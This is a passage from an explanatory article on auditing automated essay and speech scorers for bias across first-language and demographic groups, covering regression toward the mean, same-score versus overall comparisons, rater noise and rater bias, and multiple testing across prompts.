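Their follow-up, *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023), covered six questions and 15,000 students. They matched students on their reading, listening and writing, so the matching did not depend on any rating of their speech. In grades 9 to 12, the human scores already differed by an average of 0.196 standard deviations between matched first-language groups. ETS and other testing organisations class a gap of 0.17 to 0.25 as moderate. BERT's scores widened the average gap by only 0.025.

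A CSD analysis of the same recordings would have missed the gap in the human scores, because it measures BERT against those scores. But the DIF result doesn't prove that the raters were biased. Students of nearly every other first language did better at speaking than Spanish speakers with similar reading, listening and writing, and some of those students may have spoken better English than they wrote. Kwako and colleagues also point out that the index they used misses non-uniform DIF.

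### Eleven first languages in the same score band

Gayed's study of a tuned Gemma 3 model shows how much the precision of the human score matters. The model was trained on two prompts and tested on 12,100 TOEFL essays answering eight others. It put 77.8% of the essays in the same band as the raters did, and only two essays were off by two bands. Quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement and penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy barely varied by prompt.

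The public version of the essays gives only the raters' bands, which are low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5). Gayed couldn't calculate S − H in points, so he compared average system scores between first languages within each band. In every band, writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish scored higher on average than those whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The European writers' lead was smallest among low-band essays, at 0.21 points, and came to 0.33 points among medium essays and 0.30 among high ones. The languages ranked in nearly the same order in each band, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 between bands.

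The table shows each language's average offset from other essays in the same band, in standard deviations, and the share of essays the scorer put in the right band.

| First language | Offset within band | Correct, medium band | Correct, high band |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| French | +0.32 | 76.4% | 79.3% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 84.2% | 75.1% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 83.9% | 70.6% |
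| Chinese | −0.23 | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 91.9% | 51.6% |

The offset explains why German speakers had the least accurate scores in the medium band and the most accurate in the high band, while Japanese speakers had the reverse. Higher scores wrongly move medium essays into the high band, but they also keep high essays in the correct band. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the scorer had two separate problems.

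Gayed considered whether the mix of languages in the training essays could explain the offsets. Korean speakers had written 56 of the essays and Spanish speakers 52, yet their offsets had opposite signs. Chinese speakers had written the most, 83, and still had a negative offset. This is evidence against a simple effect of the number of training essays, although 11 languages are too few to rule one out.

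Gayed cautions that the offset may reflect real differences in proficiency within a band. The medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5. If German speakers in it tend to write 3.5 essays and Japanese speakers 2.5 essays, an accurate scorer should give the German speakers higher scores. The scorer may also, or instead, respond to habits of organisation or phrasing that come with a first language and that the rubric doesn't reward or penalise.

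The shares of essays in each band allow a rough estimate of the first effect. If each language's human scores followed a bell curve, the four European groups' human scores within the medium band would average about 0.1 points higher than those of the three East Asian groups. That is less than a third of the 0.33-point gap in the system scores. Real differences between students could account for more of the gap, because the estimate ignores noise in the human ratings, which would make students in the same band less alike than their ratings suggest.

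Gayed also notes that an earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu found that a tuned GPT-3.5 over-scored German speakers. That study used essays from the same collection, so stronger German essays within each band could have produced both results. The raters' original half-point scores would help separate the two explanations, because an auditor could compare German and Japanese speakers who both received a 3. The public collection does not include those scores, so Gayed suggests having new raters score a sample of the essays.

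## Why overall and same-score tests disagree

The ETS speech scorer under-scored German speakers relative to Spanish speakers overall, but over-scored them relative to Spanish speakers with the same human score. To find out how both results could be true, Loukina and colleagues built four artificial scorers whose treatment of each language they knew in advance, and ran the same tests on them.

They sampled 26,710 recorded responses to an English speaking test from 4,452 people, 742 for each of six first languages, and used a quarter of the responses for testing. Everyone took one of two versions of the test, and speakers of every language took both versions in similar numbers. Scorers often do worse on groups that are rare in the training data, but no group was rare here. Human raters' scores still differed by first language.

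| First language | Average human score | Share given a 4 | Share given a 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.35 | 41% | 5% |
| Spanish | 2.92 | 17% | 25% |
| Arabic | 2.74 | 14% | 34% |
| Korean | 2.63 | 10% | 41% |
| Chinese | 2.60 | 4% | 40% |
| Japanese | 2.29 | 2% | 63% |

### Four artificial scorers

Each artificial scorer was a linear regression that predicted the human score from a different kind of information:

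- The random scorer received a random number for each response.
- The "perfect" scorer received the human score plus a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.
- The "almost perfect" scorer received the human score plus more noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.
- The metadata scorer received the speaker's native country and the country where they took the test, and nothing about their speech.

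Only the metadata scorer had any information about a speaker's background apart from the human score. The random scorer is useless, but it cannot favour a language. An auditor would therefore want the tests to show language bias in the metadata scorer and not in the other three. The table gives the share of variance that first language explained in each test, with a dash where the effect was not significant at the 0.01 level.

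| Scorer | Correlation with human score | Squared error (OSA) | Signed error (OSD) | Signed error at equal human score (CSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 2.0% | 18.9% | – |
| Perfect | 0.97 | – | 1.2% | – |
| Almost perfect | 0.83 | 0.3% | 5.8% | – |
| Metadata | 0.44 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 20.7% |

The CSD gave the hoped-for results. The OSD nearly reversed them, since the metadata scorer, which had no access to anyone's English, had the lowest value of the four scorers. The standardised mean difference flagged the metadata scorer for all six languages, but it also put the almost perfect scorer past the 0.1 threshold for German speakers (−0.13) and Japanese speakers (+0.11).

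Loukina and colleagues suspected that these results came from differences in human scores between language groups. They drew a subset of 2,700 test responses, 450 per language, with the same distribution of human scores for each language. On this subset, first language had no significant effect on the errors of the random, perfect and almost perfect scorers, while the metadata scorer's OSD rose from 0.2% to 35.2%. The differences in human scores had therefore caused the false alarms about the first three scorers and hidden the metadata scorer's bias. However, few German speakers had low scores and few Japanese speakers had a 4, so 80% of the matched responses were 3s, and the subset provides little evidence about the ends of the scale.

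### The pull toward the mean

The almost perfect scorer is simple enough to show where its error for German speakers comes from. It sees a number that is part human score and part noise. If that number is unusually high, some of the height is probably noise, so the best guess at the human score is somewhat lower. A regression that minimises squared error makes this allowance by giving the number a weight below 1:

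b = variance of H / (variance of H + variance of noise) = 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.25) = 0.69

Let m be the average human score over the whole sample, about 2.75. The system score is then

S = m + b(H − m) + noise

and subtracting H from both sides gives the scoring error:

S − H = −(1 − b)(H − m) + noise

A response with a human score of 4 loses 0.31 × 1.25 = 0.39 points on average, and a response with a 1 gains 0.54 points. In a group's average the noise cancels out, which leaves

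average error of a group = −(1 − b)(group mean − m)

For German speakers this is −0.31 × (3.35 − 2.75), or −0.19. Their average should therefore fall from 3.35 to 3.16, the figure Loukina and colleagues report. Japanese speakers should gain 0.14 points.

None of this depends on first language. Japanese and German speakers with a score of 4 lose the same amount on average. But 41% of the German speakers' responses had a 4, compared with 2% of the Japanese speakers', so the loss falls mostly on German speakers.

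Loukina and colleagues attribute the larger errors at the ends of the scale to noise combined with the shortage of 1s and 4s in the training data. But noise in the scorer's information is enough to cause the pull, because it lowers b whatever the distribution of scores. The pull produces a gap between groups only if the groups' average human scores differ.

The same reasoning predicts the OSD. In any scorer fitted by least squares, b equals the square of its correlation with the human score, r². If the scorer also ignores language, the variance between the groups' average errors is (1 − b)² times the variance between their average human scores. The total variance of the errors is (1 − b) times the total variance of the human scores. Dividing one by the other gives

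OSD = (1 − r²) × share of variance in H that first language explains

That share is about 18.7%, based on the averages in the first table. The formula predicts an OSD of 18.7% for the random scorer (18.9% published), 5.8% for the almost perfect one (5.8% published) and 1.1% for the perfect one (1.2% published). The pull therefore accounts for nearly all of the apparent language bias in these three scorers.

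Rescaling the system scores to have the same spread as the human scores reduces the pull toward the mean but doesn't remove it. It raises b from r² to r, here from 0.69 to 0.83, and reduces German speakers' average loss from 0.19 points to 0.10. The remaining loss is 0.13 standard deviations, the same as the SMD that exceeded the warning threshold.

### Why a correction fails the other test

A developer could make the almost perfect scorer pass the overall test by adding 0.19 points to every German speaker's score and subtracting 0.14 from every Japanese speaker's. Each group's average error would then be zero. But a German speaker and a Japanese speaker whose responses had the same human score would receive scores 0.33 points apart, on average, purely because of their first language.

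For any two groups and any scorer that follows a straight line with the same b in both,

overall gap = same-score gap − (1 − b) × gap in human scores

The overall gap and the same-score gap can both be zero only if the last term is zero, which requires either b = 1 or equal average human scores. If the averages differ and b is below 1, a scorer that has no gap on one test must have a gap on the other.

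Loukina and colleagues give a slightly stricter condition, writing that a scorer can be fair on all their measures if it predicts human scores perfectly or if the groups have identical score distributions. For the two tests of direction, b = 1 is enough, and a scorer can have b = 1 without being perfect. For example, the almost perfect scorer's input, a human score plus noise, would pass both tests if it were used directly as the system score, without the regression. However, its mean squared error would be 0.25 instead of 0.17, because there would be no regression to discount the noise.

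The equation also explains the contradictory results on the real scorer. The raters scored German speakers 0.43 points higher than Spanish speakers. For the overall gap to be −0.11 and the same-score gap +0.16, 1 − b must be about 0.6. The published estimates for Chinese and Korean speakers give nearly the same value. So within a language, the real scorer's scores rose by only about 0.4 points for each extra point from the raters.

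Relative to Spanish speakers, German speakers lost about 0.27 points through this pull and gained 0.16 because the scorer rated them higher at the same human score. Japanese speakers were 0.63 points below Spanish speakers in the human scores, so the pull raised them by nearly 0.4 points relative to Spanish speakers, enough to offset their same-score gap of −0.33 in the overall comparison.

### Comparing responses with the same system score

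A university that receives a system score usually has no human score to compare it with. Its admissions staff need to know whether a 2.6 from the scorer means the same thing for a German speaker as for a Japanese speaker. Checking this requires a third comparison, of human scores among responses with the same system score. Loukina and colleagues mention this comparison but leave it for later work.

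The published score distributions let us calculate how human scores differ between groups with the same system score, for the almost perfect scorer. A system score of 2.58 corresponds to an underlying value of 2.5, which is as likely to come from a human score of 2 raised by noise as from a 3 lowered by it. Among German speakers, 3s outnumber 2s by about 11 to 1, so roughly 90% of those with this system score received a 3 from the raters. Among Japanese speakers, 2s outnumber 3s by about 3 to 2, so only 39% of those with this system score received a 3. The average human score at this system score is 2.93 for German speakers and 2.39 for Japanese speakers.

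So a scorer that ignores language and passes the same-score test fails the overall test badly. It understates German speakers' human scores by a third of a point and overstates Japanese speakers' by a fifth of a point.

The published averages, correlation and regression estimates allow a rough calculation for the real scorer, assuming that the relationships are linear and that scores are equally spread out within each language. The table shows the scorer's error for each language relative to Spanish speakers, in points.

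| Comparison | German speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | −0.11 | no significant difference |
| Same human score | +0.16 | −0.33 |
| Same system score (estimated) | about −0.13 | slightly positive, below +0.1 |

Japanese speakers get three different verdicts from the same scores: no detectable bias, under-scoring by a third of a point, and slight over-scoring.

The conflict is much older than automated scoring. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces it to American research on admissions and hiring tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1968 Anne Cleary, a researcher at ETS, called a test biased if predictions from a common regression line were consistently too high or too low for a group. This is the comparison at equal system score, with later college grades in place of the human score. Cleary applied it to the SAT, an American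 admissions test, at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

In 1971 Richard Darlington expressed the competing definitions as correlations, which makes them easy to compare. Suppose that group membership correlates at 0.2 with the human score, and that the system score correlates at 0.71 with the human score, as in the ETS scorer. The definitions then allow different correlations between group membership and the system score:

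- 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.14, if students with the same human score should receive the same system score on average
- 0.20, if the gap between groups should be the same in both sets of scores, measured in standard deviations
- 0.2 / 0.71 = 0.28, if students with the same system score should have the same human score on average

The three figures are equal only if the scorer is perfect or the groups don't differ in human scores. The middle figure is a compromise between the other two, but Darlington warned that a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody".

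Economists found the same disagreement in studies of pay. *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) describes an analysis of 272 academics at the University of Illinois. Men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, which suggests discrimination against women. Yet women had published about two fewer articles in five years than men on the same salary, which suggests discrimination against men. Comparisons at equal pay tended to show less discrimination than comparisons at equal qualifications, and Goldberger remarks that employers facing lawsuits found equal-pay comparisons attractive for this reason.

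Some economists argued that comparisons at equal pay were more trustworthy because publications measure an academic's quality imperfectly. Goldberger showed that imperfect measurement alone doesn't justify this conclusion. If the publication count is a noisy measure of the qualification that determines productivity, comparing people with equal counts exaggerates the discrimination. But if publications contribute to productivity, along with other influences unrelated to sex or publications, the same comparison measures the discrimination correctly. An auditor who compares students with equal human scores faces a similar question about how those scores relate to skill.

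### Trade-offs among three real scorers

Loukina and colleagues also trained two alternatives to the baseline speech scorer. One used a separate regression for each of the six first languages, and the other was the reduced version with 34 of the 77 features.

| Scorer | Correlation with human score | OSD | CSD | OSD on the matched subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regression for each language | 0.72 | – | 13.5% | 22.2% |
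| Baseline, 77 features | 0.71 | 1.7% | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| Reduced, 34 features | 0.67 | 4.5% | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The language-specific scorer is the best of the three on the overall test and the worst on the same-score test. Each regression pulls its speakers' scores toward their own language group's mean, so no group gains or loses on average. But it pulls the score for a German speaker's response toward 3.35 and the score for an equally good response from a Japanese speaker toward 2.29. The scorer passes the overall test by using the speaker's first language, much as the metadata scorer did. Loukina and colleagues warn that a developer who trains a model to minimise overall differences may unintentionally get this result if the model can infer the group from the speech.

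The baseline scorer did not take people's language as an input, but some of its features carried information about it. The scorer therefore pulled people's scores partly toward the whole-sample average and partly toward the average of their own language group. Removing the features most closely tied to language shifted the pull toward the whole-sample average. The same-score differences halved, and the overall differences more than doubled.

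By the formula for a scorer that ignores language, such a scorer with the baseline's correlation of 0.71 would have a CSD of zero and an OSD of about 9%. The baseline's OSD is only 1.7% because its same-score differences largely offset the pull. On the matched subset, where every language has the same human scores and the pull cannot create a gap, the baseline's OSD rises to 11.2% and the ranking of the three scorers reverses.

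First language explained only 0.2% to 0.4% of the variance in squared error for all three scorers, so the OSA doesn't help in choosing between them. Loukina and colleagues don't rank the fairness definitions in general. They suggest that equal accuracy might matter most if countries use a scorer separately and nobody compares scores between countries, but that a scorer with same-score differences would be unacceptable in a high-stakes international test.

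The two sources of error also need different remedies. When the pull causes the error, Loukina and colleagues recommend making the scorer more accurate for everyone, particularly at the ends of the scale. Searching for peculiarities in how German speakers talk would be wasted effort. When a gap remains at the same human score, it makes sense to examine the features.

Work on essay scorers gives some support to the hope that accuracy and fairness can improve together. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) measured the gap between native speakers and learners of English as a second language among essays with high human scores. With DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, the average error was 0.103 higher for native speakers, on a scale where "high" meant a human score above 0.8. Two remedies had very different costs:

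- Adversarial debiasing, which discourages a model from encoding the writer's group, cut the gap to 0.071 but lowered agreement with the raters (quadratic weighted kappa) from 0.728 to 0.701.
- The study's own method, a form of contrastive learning, cut the gap to 0.062 and raised agreement to 0.756.

A model that recognises learners' writing and pulls its scores toward the learners' lower average would produce this gap at the top. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) attributes a similar pattern to a shortage of high-scoring English language learners in the training data. Its remedy is to create more examples by rewriting other students' strong answers in the style of English language learners while keeping the content. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that rarely sees an excellent essay in learners' English is likely to associate that style with lower scores.

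### Inflated scores for low-scoring groups

*Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Ch'ng and Chua, June 2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret an overall test without the same-score comparison. Ch'ng and Chua trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on the ASAP 2.0 school essays. The model's agreement with the human scores was 0.727.

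| Group | Average human score | Average system score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with disabilities | 2.36 | 2.56 | +0.20 |
| Students without | 3.03 | 3.13 | +0.10 |
| English language learners | 2.51 | 2.65 | +0.14 |
| Other students | 3.03 | 3.14 | +0.11 |
| Economically disadvantaged students | 2.77 | 2.89 | +0.12 |
| Other students | 3.17 | 3.28 | +0.11 |

Ch'ng and Chua attribute the inflation to regression to the mean. That could explain why students with disabilities gained more than others, but not why every group gained. Regression to the mean should have lowered the scores of groups above the average, yet the scores of Asian and Pacific Islander students, which were the highest under human scoring, also rose, from 3.32 to 3.39. Something else must have raised scores across the whole scale by about a tenth of a point. The cause may be the training procedure, which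 penalised errors more heavily on rare scores such as 6, which only 200 essays had.

They also suggest that the model did worse on students with disabilities because its training data included too few of their essays, 2,977 against 17,746. That may have contributed, but the ETS simulations produced the same kind of gap with groups of equal size.

Ch'ng and Chua tested for bias by comparing the model's scoring errors between pairs of groups, without holding the human score fixed. The model passed 15 of the 19 tests. It failed on disability but passed on economic disadvantage (p = 0.96), where the groups' average errors differed by only 0.01 points.

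That pass looks less reassuring given the pull. The raters scored economically disadvantaged students 0.40 points below the others. An agreement of 0.727 implies a b of about 0.73 if the system scores were as spread out as the human scores, and a lower b if they were less spread out. If a scorer with a b of 0.73 treated equally rated essays alike, it would over-score disadvantaged students by about 0.11 points more than other students. The actual difference was 0.01, so disadvantaged students may have received about 0.1 points less than others with the same human score. This is only an estimate from averages, and errors in the human scores could produce part of such a gap. A same-score test on the individual essays could check this.

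Ch'ng and Chua then trained a second version that received each student's demographic details along with the essay. Agreement with the raters fell to 0.656, and the model passed only 12 of the 19 tests. The average error rose to +0.40 for students with disabilities, compared with +0.23 for those without. It also rose to +0.29 for economically disadvantaged students, compared with +0.22 for others. They conclude that the demographic details led the model to favour marginalised groups.

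But if the model had learned to predict human scores from those details, its scores would have moved the other way. The raters gave disadvantaged students lower scores on average, so the label "economically disadvantaged" would have lowered those students' system scores, as country of origin did for Japanese speakers in the ETS metadata scorer. The second version was less accurate, and a general loss of accuracy produces larger over-scoring of low-scoring groups.

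## Checking the human scores

Every measure so far treats the human score as correct, but raters can be wrong in two ways. One is random error, where two raters give the same essay different scores for reasons unrelated to the student. This can make a fair scorer fail a same-score test. The other is systematic bias, where raters tend to score one group's work lower or higher than equally good work from another group, which can let an unfair scorer pass every test.

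Test theory describes random error with a simple model, which Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, applies to essay scoring. Each human score is a true score plus an error:

H = T + error

The true score, T, is the average score that all possible raters would give the response. Reliability, r, is the share of the variance in H that comes from T. The correlation between two raters' scores for the same responses estimates r, and it was 0.66 in the ETS speech study.

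### How rating noise creates a gap

Consider a German speaker and a Japanese speaker who both received a 3 in that study. German speakers averaged 3.35, so a 3 was a low score for them, and some of their 3s were unlucky ratings of better responses. Japanese speakers averaged 2.29, so some of their 3s were lucky ratings of weaker ones. The best estimate of a true score therefore lies between the human score and the group's average:

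expected T = group mean + r × (H − group mean)

With r = 0.66, this gives 3.12 for the German speaker and 2.76 for the Japanese speaker, a difference of 0.36 points. The difference is the same at every human score, because it equals

(1 − r) × gap between the group means = 0.34 × 1.06 = 0.36

A scorer that always returned the true score would give German speakers with a human score of 3 an average of 3.12 and Japanese speakers with the same human score an average of 2.76. A same-score test would therefore show a gap of 0.36 points in German speakers' favour. The overall test would correctly show no gap, because rating errors average out within each group. The scorer's CSD would be (1 − r) times the share of variance in human scores that first language explains, or 0.34 × 18.7% = 6.4%. The real ETS scorer had a CSD of 6.2%.

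The table repeats the calculation for each language, relative to Spanish speakers, and sets it beside the same-score gaps that Loukina and colleagues published.

| First language | Gap in human scores | Same-score gap for a perfect scorer | Same-score gap for the real scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.43 | +0.15 | +0.16 |
| Arabic | −0.18 | −0.06 | not significant |
| Korean | −0.29 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
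| Chinese | −0.32 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Japanese | −0.63 | −0.21 | −0.33 |

The columns match closely except for Japanese speakers. The real gap between German and Japanese speakers was 0.49 points, compared with 0.36 for the perfect scorer.

This illustration doesn't show that noise caused the real gaps. It assumes that ratings were equally reliable for every language and that scores were equally spread out within each. The 0.66 is uncertain because it comes from only about 400 double-scored responses. It also pools all six languages, which raises the correlation because both raters tend to score German speakers higher than Japanese speakers. Reliability within a language would be about 0.58, which would increase the false gap to 0.44 points. However, the real scorer's scores rose by only about 0.4 points for each extra point from the raters, which would shrink any gap that noise produced.

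### Collecting second ratings

The most direct remedy is to have more people score each response. Averaging two independent ratings halves the error variance, which raises reliability from 0.66 to 0.80 and cuts the false gap from 0.36 points to 0.22. Reducing the gap to below 0.1 points would take five ratings per response.

Few testing programmes can afford that. Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency*, a paper from the testing company Measurement Incorporated, reports that American states typically double-score 10% to 20% of written responses. That is enough to estimate how noisy the ratings are if the programme picks the responses at random and keeps both original scores.

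Many programmes send disagreements between raters to a supervisor and keep only the corrected score. Palermo objects to this when only some responses get a second reading. In his example, two students write answers of similar quality. One gets a 0 and a 1 from two raters, and a supervisor settles on 1. The other gets a 0 from a single rater, and nobody checks it. The practice also complicates an audit, because the file then mixes human scores of different reliability, and the supervised scores are weak evidence about the rest.

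Auditors should also estimate reliability separately for each group where they have enough double-scored responses. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* includes agreement between human raters by subgroup among its checks. Noisy ratings inflate the scorer's apparent error:

mean squared error against H = mean squared error against T + variance of rating error

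If raters are less consistent on one group's essays, the OSA will show a difference in accuracy even when the scorer is equally close to the true scores of both groups. This would fit the small language biases in the French certification essays, which appeared only where raters agreed weakly. For those essays, *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* also reports an OSA of 0.20 for one scorer and an OSD of 0.15 for another, but no effect of gender.

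Subtracting the rating error gives a fairer picture of accuracy. For the ETS speech scorer, the mean squared error against the human scores was about 0.28, and the rating error accounts for about 0.19 of that, leaving 0.09. The usual summary is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) defines as

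PRMSE = 1 − mean squared error against T / variance of T

The variance of the true scores was about 0.38, so the PRMSE was about 0.76. A single human rating had a mean squared error of 0.19, so on average it was further from the true score than the machine's score was. This calculation assumes that the machine's errors are unrelated to those of individual raters.

Uto's simulations show how noise in human ratings limits the agreement that even a perfect scorer can reach. He generated 1,000 true scores on a scale of 0 to 10 and added noise to produce two ratings of each, repeating the process 100 times at each noise level. When the noise was heavy enough that the two raters' quadratic weighted kappa was only 0.68, a scorer that always gave the true score reached 0.89 against the average of their ratings. A scorer could have exceeded that on those data only by fitting the raters' errors.

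### Comparing students with the same true score

A same-score test is meant to check whether students with equal skill receive equal scores. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines bias in a model as different scores for people at the same true level of a trait. Auditors cannot observe the true level, but they can use a sample of double-scored responses to correct the test for noise.

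Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), two ETS researchers, propose doing this with errors-in-variables regression, which has three steps:

1. The auditor estimates the variance of the rating error from the double-scored responses. If the two ratings have the same average, it is half the mean squared difference between them.
2. The auditor regresses S on H and group, but subtracts the error variance from the variance of H when calculating the slope. Noise in H flattens the slope, and the subtraction restores it.
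3. The gap between groups that remains is the estimated difference at equal true scores.

The imaginary perfect scorer's average scores for German and Japanese speakers differ by 1.06 points. An ordinary regression gives a slope of 0.66, which explains only 0.66 × 1.06 = 0.70 points as a difference in skill and leaves the false gap of 0.36. With the corrected slope of 1, skill explains all 1.06 points.

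We can roughly apply the same correction to the real ETS scorer. Its slope of about 0.4 becomes 0.61 if reliability within a language is 0.66, or 0.69 if it is 0.58. The 0.49-point gap between German and Japanese speakers then shrinks to between 0.18 and 0.27 points. So rating noise could explain around half of the gap, and explaining the rest would still require investigating the scorer's features.

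Johnson and McCaffrey also describe a structural equation model, which treats the true score as an unobserved quantity underlying both the human ratings and the system score. The auditor fits the model twice, first assuming that the scorer behaves identically in every group, then letting its average, slope and spread of errors vary between groups. If the second version fits significantly better, the scorer treats equally skilled students from different groups differently. This test can catch a gap that changes with skill, which a single estimate per group would miss, but it relies on the scores being roughly normally distributed.

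They tried both methods on three reading questions from a large American middle-school test, with between 16,000 and 18,500 responses each, about 5% of them double-scored. Their deliberately simple scorer used pairs of adjacent characters in the answer. They found significant unfairness on all three questions with the structural equation model, and on two with the errors-in-variables test (p = 0.13 for the other). With samples this large, the size of the gaps matters more than their statistical significance. On the first two questions, the widest gap between racial or ethnic groups was about 0.05 points on a three-point scale. On the third, it was 0.22 points on a four-point scale, in favor of Asian students over American Indian and Alaska Native students with the same true score.

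That last gap can be traced to the character pairs students used. Four of the five pairs that most favoured Asian students appeared in the question itself, in phrases such as "more persuasive", which Asian students were more likely to repeat. Asian students also used more distinct pairs, 127 on average compared with 82, and this difference alone added about 0.07 points to their advantage. People who know the subject and the rubric would have to judge whether repeating the question's words is part of a good answer.

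Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, make the same comparison differently, by combining H and S into a weighted sum that keeps all their information about T. Among responses with the same sum, true skill no longer affects how the sum is split between the human and machine scores, so a difference between groups in that split suggests unfairness. Johnson and McCaffrey do not settle which of the three methods works best.

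All three methods depend on the true score, T, being fair. T is the average of the scores raters would give, so it includes any bias the raters share.

### Bias that a scorer copies

Suppose every essay from two groups is worth a 3, but raters score group B's essays half a point too low. The table compares a scorer that has learned the raters' error with one that scores the essays correctly.

| Scorer | Score, group A | Score, group B | S − H, group A | S − H, group B |
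|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores correctly | 3 | 3 | 0 | +0.5 |

The copying scorer has no errors when measured against the human scores, so its mean signed error, MAED, OSD, OSA and CSD are all zero. The correct scorer fails the tests of direction because it appears to favour group B. A developer who adjusted it until it passed would add the raters' bias to its scores.

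Double-scoring wouldn't reveal the problem, because two raters who both take half a point off will agree with each other, and high agreement is usually taken as a sign of quality.

An automated scorer can learn bias from human raters without being told anyone's group. If raters mark down a phrase that is common in one group's writing and that the rubric doesn't penalize, a model trained on their scores will mark it down too. Loukina and colleagues note that computers can often identify a person's first language from their writing or speech, so a model can also learn a bias that isn't tied to any single feature.

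Whether a harsh rater causes this kind of bias depends on how essays are assigned. Jin and Eckes (2022) describe severity, a rater's tendency to give lower scores than others would, as the main concern of research on rater effects. When a programme assigns essays to raters at random, a severe rater lowers scores in every group and mostly adds noise. But if each country's essays go to local raters, and raters in some countries are more severe, students in those countries get lower scores for the same quality of work.

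Researchers have known about the problem for years. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) warns against treating human scores simply as a gold standard, although it describes comparisons with them as an intuitive way to measure fairness. *Machines Imitating Humans*, an article by Nesbitt and Quesen for the American research organisation WestEd, makes a similar point about machines that reproduce raters' biases. Yet the testing framework in Debelak and Ziegler's *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, published in July 2026, still uses expert ratings as the "gold standard" for validity. Its fairness check requires similar accuracy across groups and a mean signed error near zero in each, and the copying scorer would pass it.

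### Evidence from outside the ratings

To find a shared bias, an auditor needs evidence independent of the raters' scores, such as another measure of the same skill. In *Evaluating validity and bias for hand-calculated and automated written expression curriculum-based measurement*, Matta checked the automated writing scores of 609 students against a separate standardised writing test and found no evidence of bias between African American and Hispanic students. The study did not compare either group with White students, and Matta recommends that later work include majority groups.

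Kwako and colleagues used the same strategy when they matched students on reading, listening and writing. As in their study, the other measure may test a somewhat different skill and may have its own bias.

An auditor with several imperfect measures of a skill can fit a model to estimate the skill itself. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) recommends such measurement models for outcomes that contain errors. These models assume that once the true skill is fixed, the errors in one measure are unrelated to the errors in another. Raters who share a prejudice break that assumption, so adding more such raters doesn't help. A teacher's assessment, a portfolio and a test marked by a different organisation are better additional measures, though none is sure to be neutral.

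Blind re-rating is a more direct check. New raters score a sample of the same responses without seeing the student's name, school or country. If a group's scores rise relative to the others, the hidden information had probably been lowering them. The original and new raters should have the same training, or a change in standards could look like an effect of blinding. Researchers can also test the effect of names alone by randomly putting different names on copies of the same essay.

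Blinded raters can still recognise a group from its writing, and in a speaking test they hear the accent. Having some raters score written transcripts removes the accent, but it also removes pronunciation, which a speaking test is supposed to measure.

The third approach is to study the raters. Many programmes mix "validity responses", which experts have already scored, into raters' ordinary work. Palermo recommends them as an outside reference for each rater's accuracy. For a fairness audit, the set must include plenty of responses from every group, and the auditor must compare raters' average errors by group as well as overall. With rating errors as large as those in the ETS speech data, detecting a bias of 0.1 points between two groups would take about 300 ratings per group. Those ratings should cover many responses, so that a few unusual ones don't skew the result.

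Statistical models of raters can also show that one rater is harsher than the rest towards a particular group. But these models compare raters with one another, so they can't detect a bias that all the raters share. Validity responses can reveal a shared bias only if the experts who set the benchmark scores don't have it too.

If these checks suggest a bias but can't measure it precisely, the auditor can test how much it would matter. Suppose raters scored Japanese speakers in the ETS data 0.2 points too low. Correcting the human scores would lower Japanese speakers' average scoring error by the full 0.2 points, so the overall comparison with Spanish speakers would change from no significant difference to clear under-scoring. The same-score gap would change less, from −0.33 to about −0.41, because the scorer's scores rise by only 0.4 points for each point of human score. Rater bias against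 Japanese speakers could therefore overturn the overall pass here, but not the same-score failure. Raters would have to have favoured Japanese speakers by more than 0.8 points to account for the whole same-score gap.

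## Testing one scorer on many prompts

Most writing tests use many prompts, and a scorer that treats two groups alike on one prompt may not do so on another. Auditors therefore often repeat the same comparison on every prompt. Each comparison can produce a false alarm, so an auditor who runs enough of them will probably find a "significant" gap even in a perfectly fair scorer.

### How often a fair scorer fails

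Suppose a scorer treats two groups identically on all twelve prompts, and an auditor tests each prompt at the 5% level. The scorer has a 95% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all twelve is 0.95¹², or 54%. The chance of at least one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore 46%. *Guidelines for Multiple Testing in Impact Evaluations* (Schochet, 2008) gives rates of 23% for five tests, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50.

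The 46% chance of at least one false alarm depends on the tests being independent. If all twelve always passed or failed together, the chance would be 5%. It cannot exceed 12 × 5%, or 60%. The expected number of false alarms is 0.6 in every case, because averages add whether or not the tests are independent.

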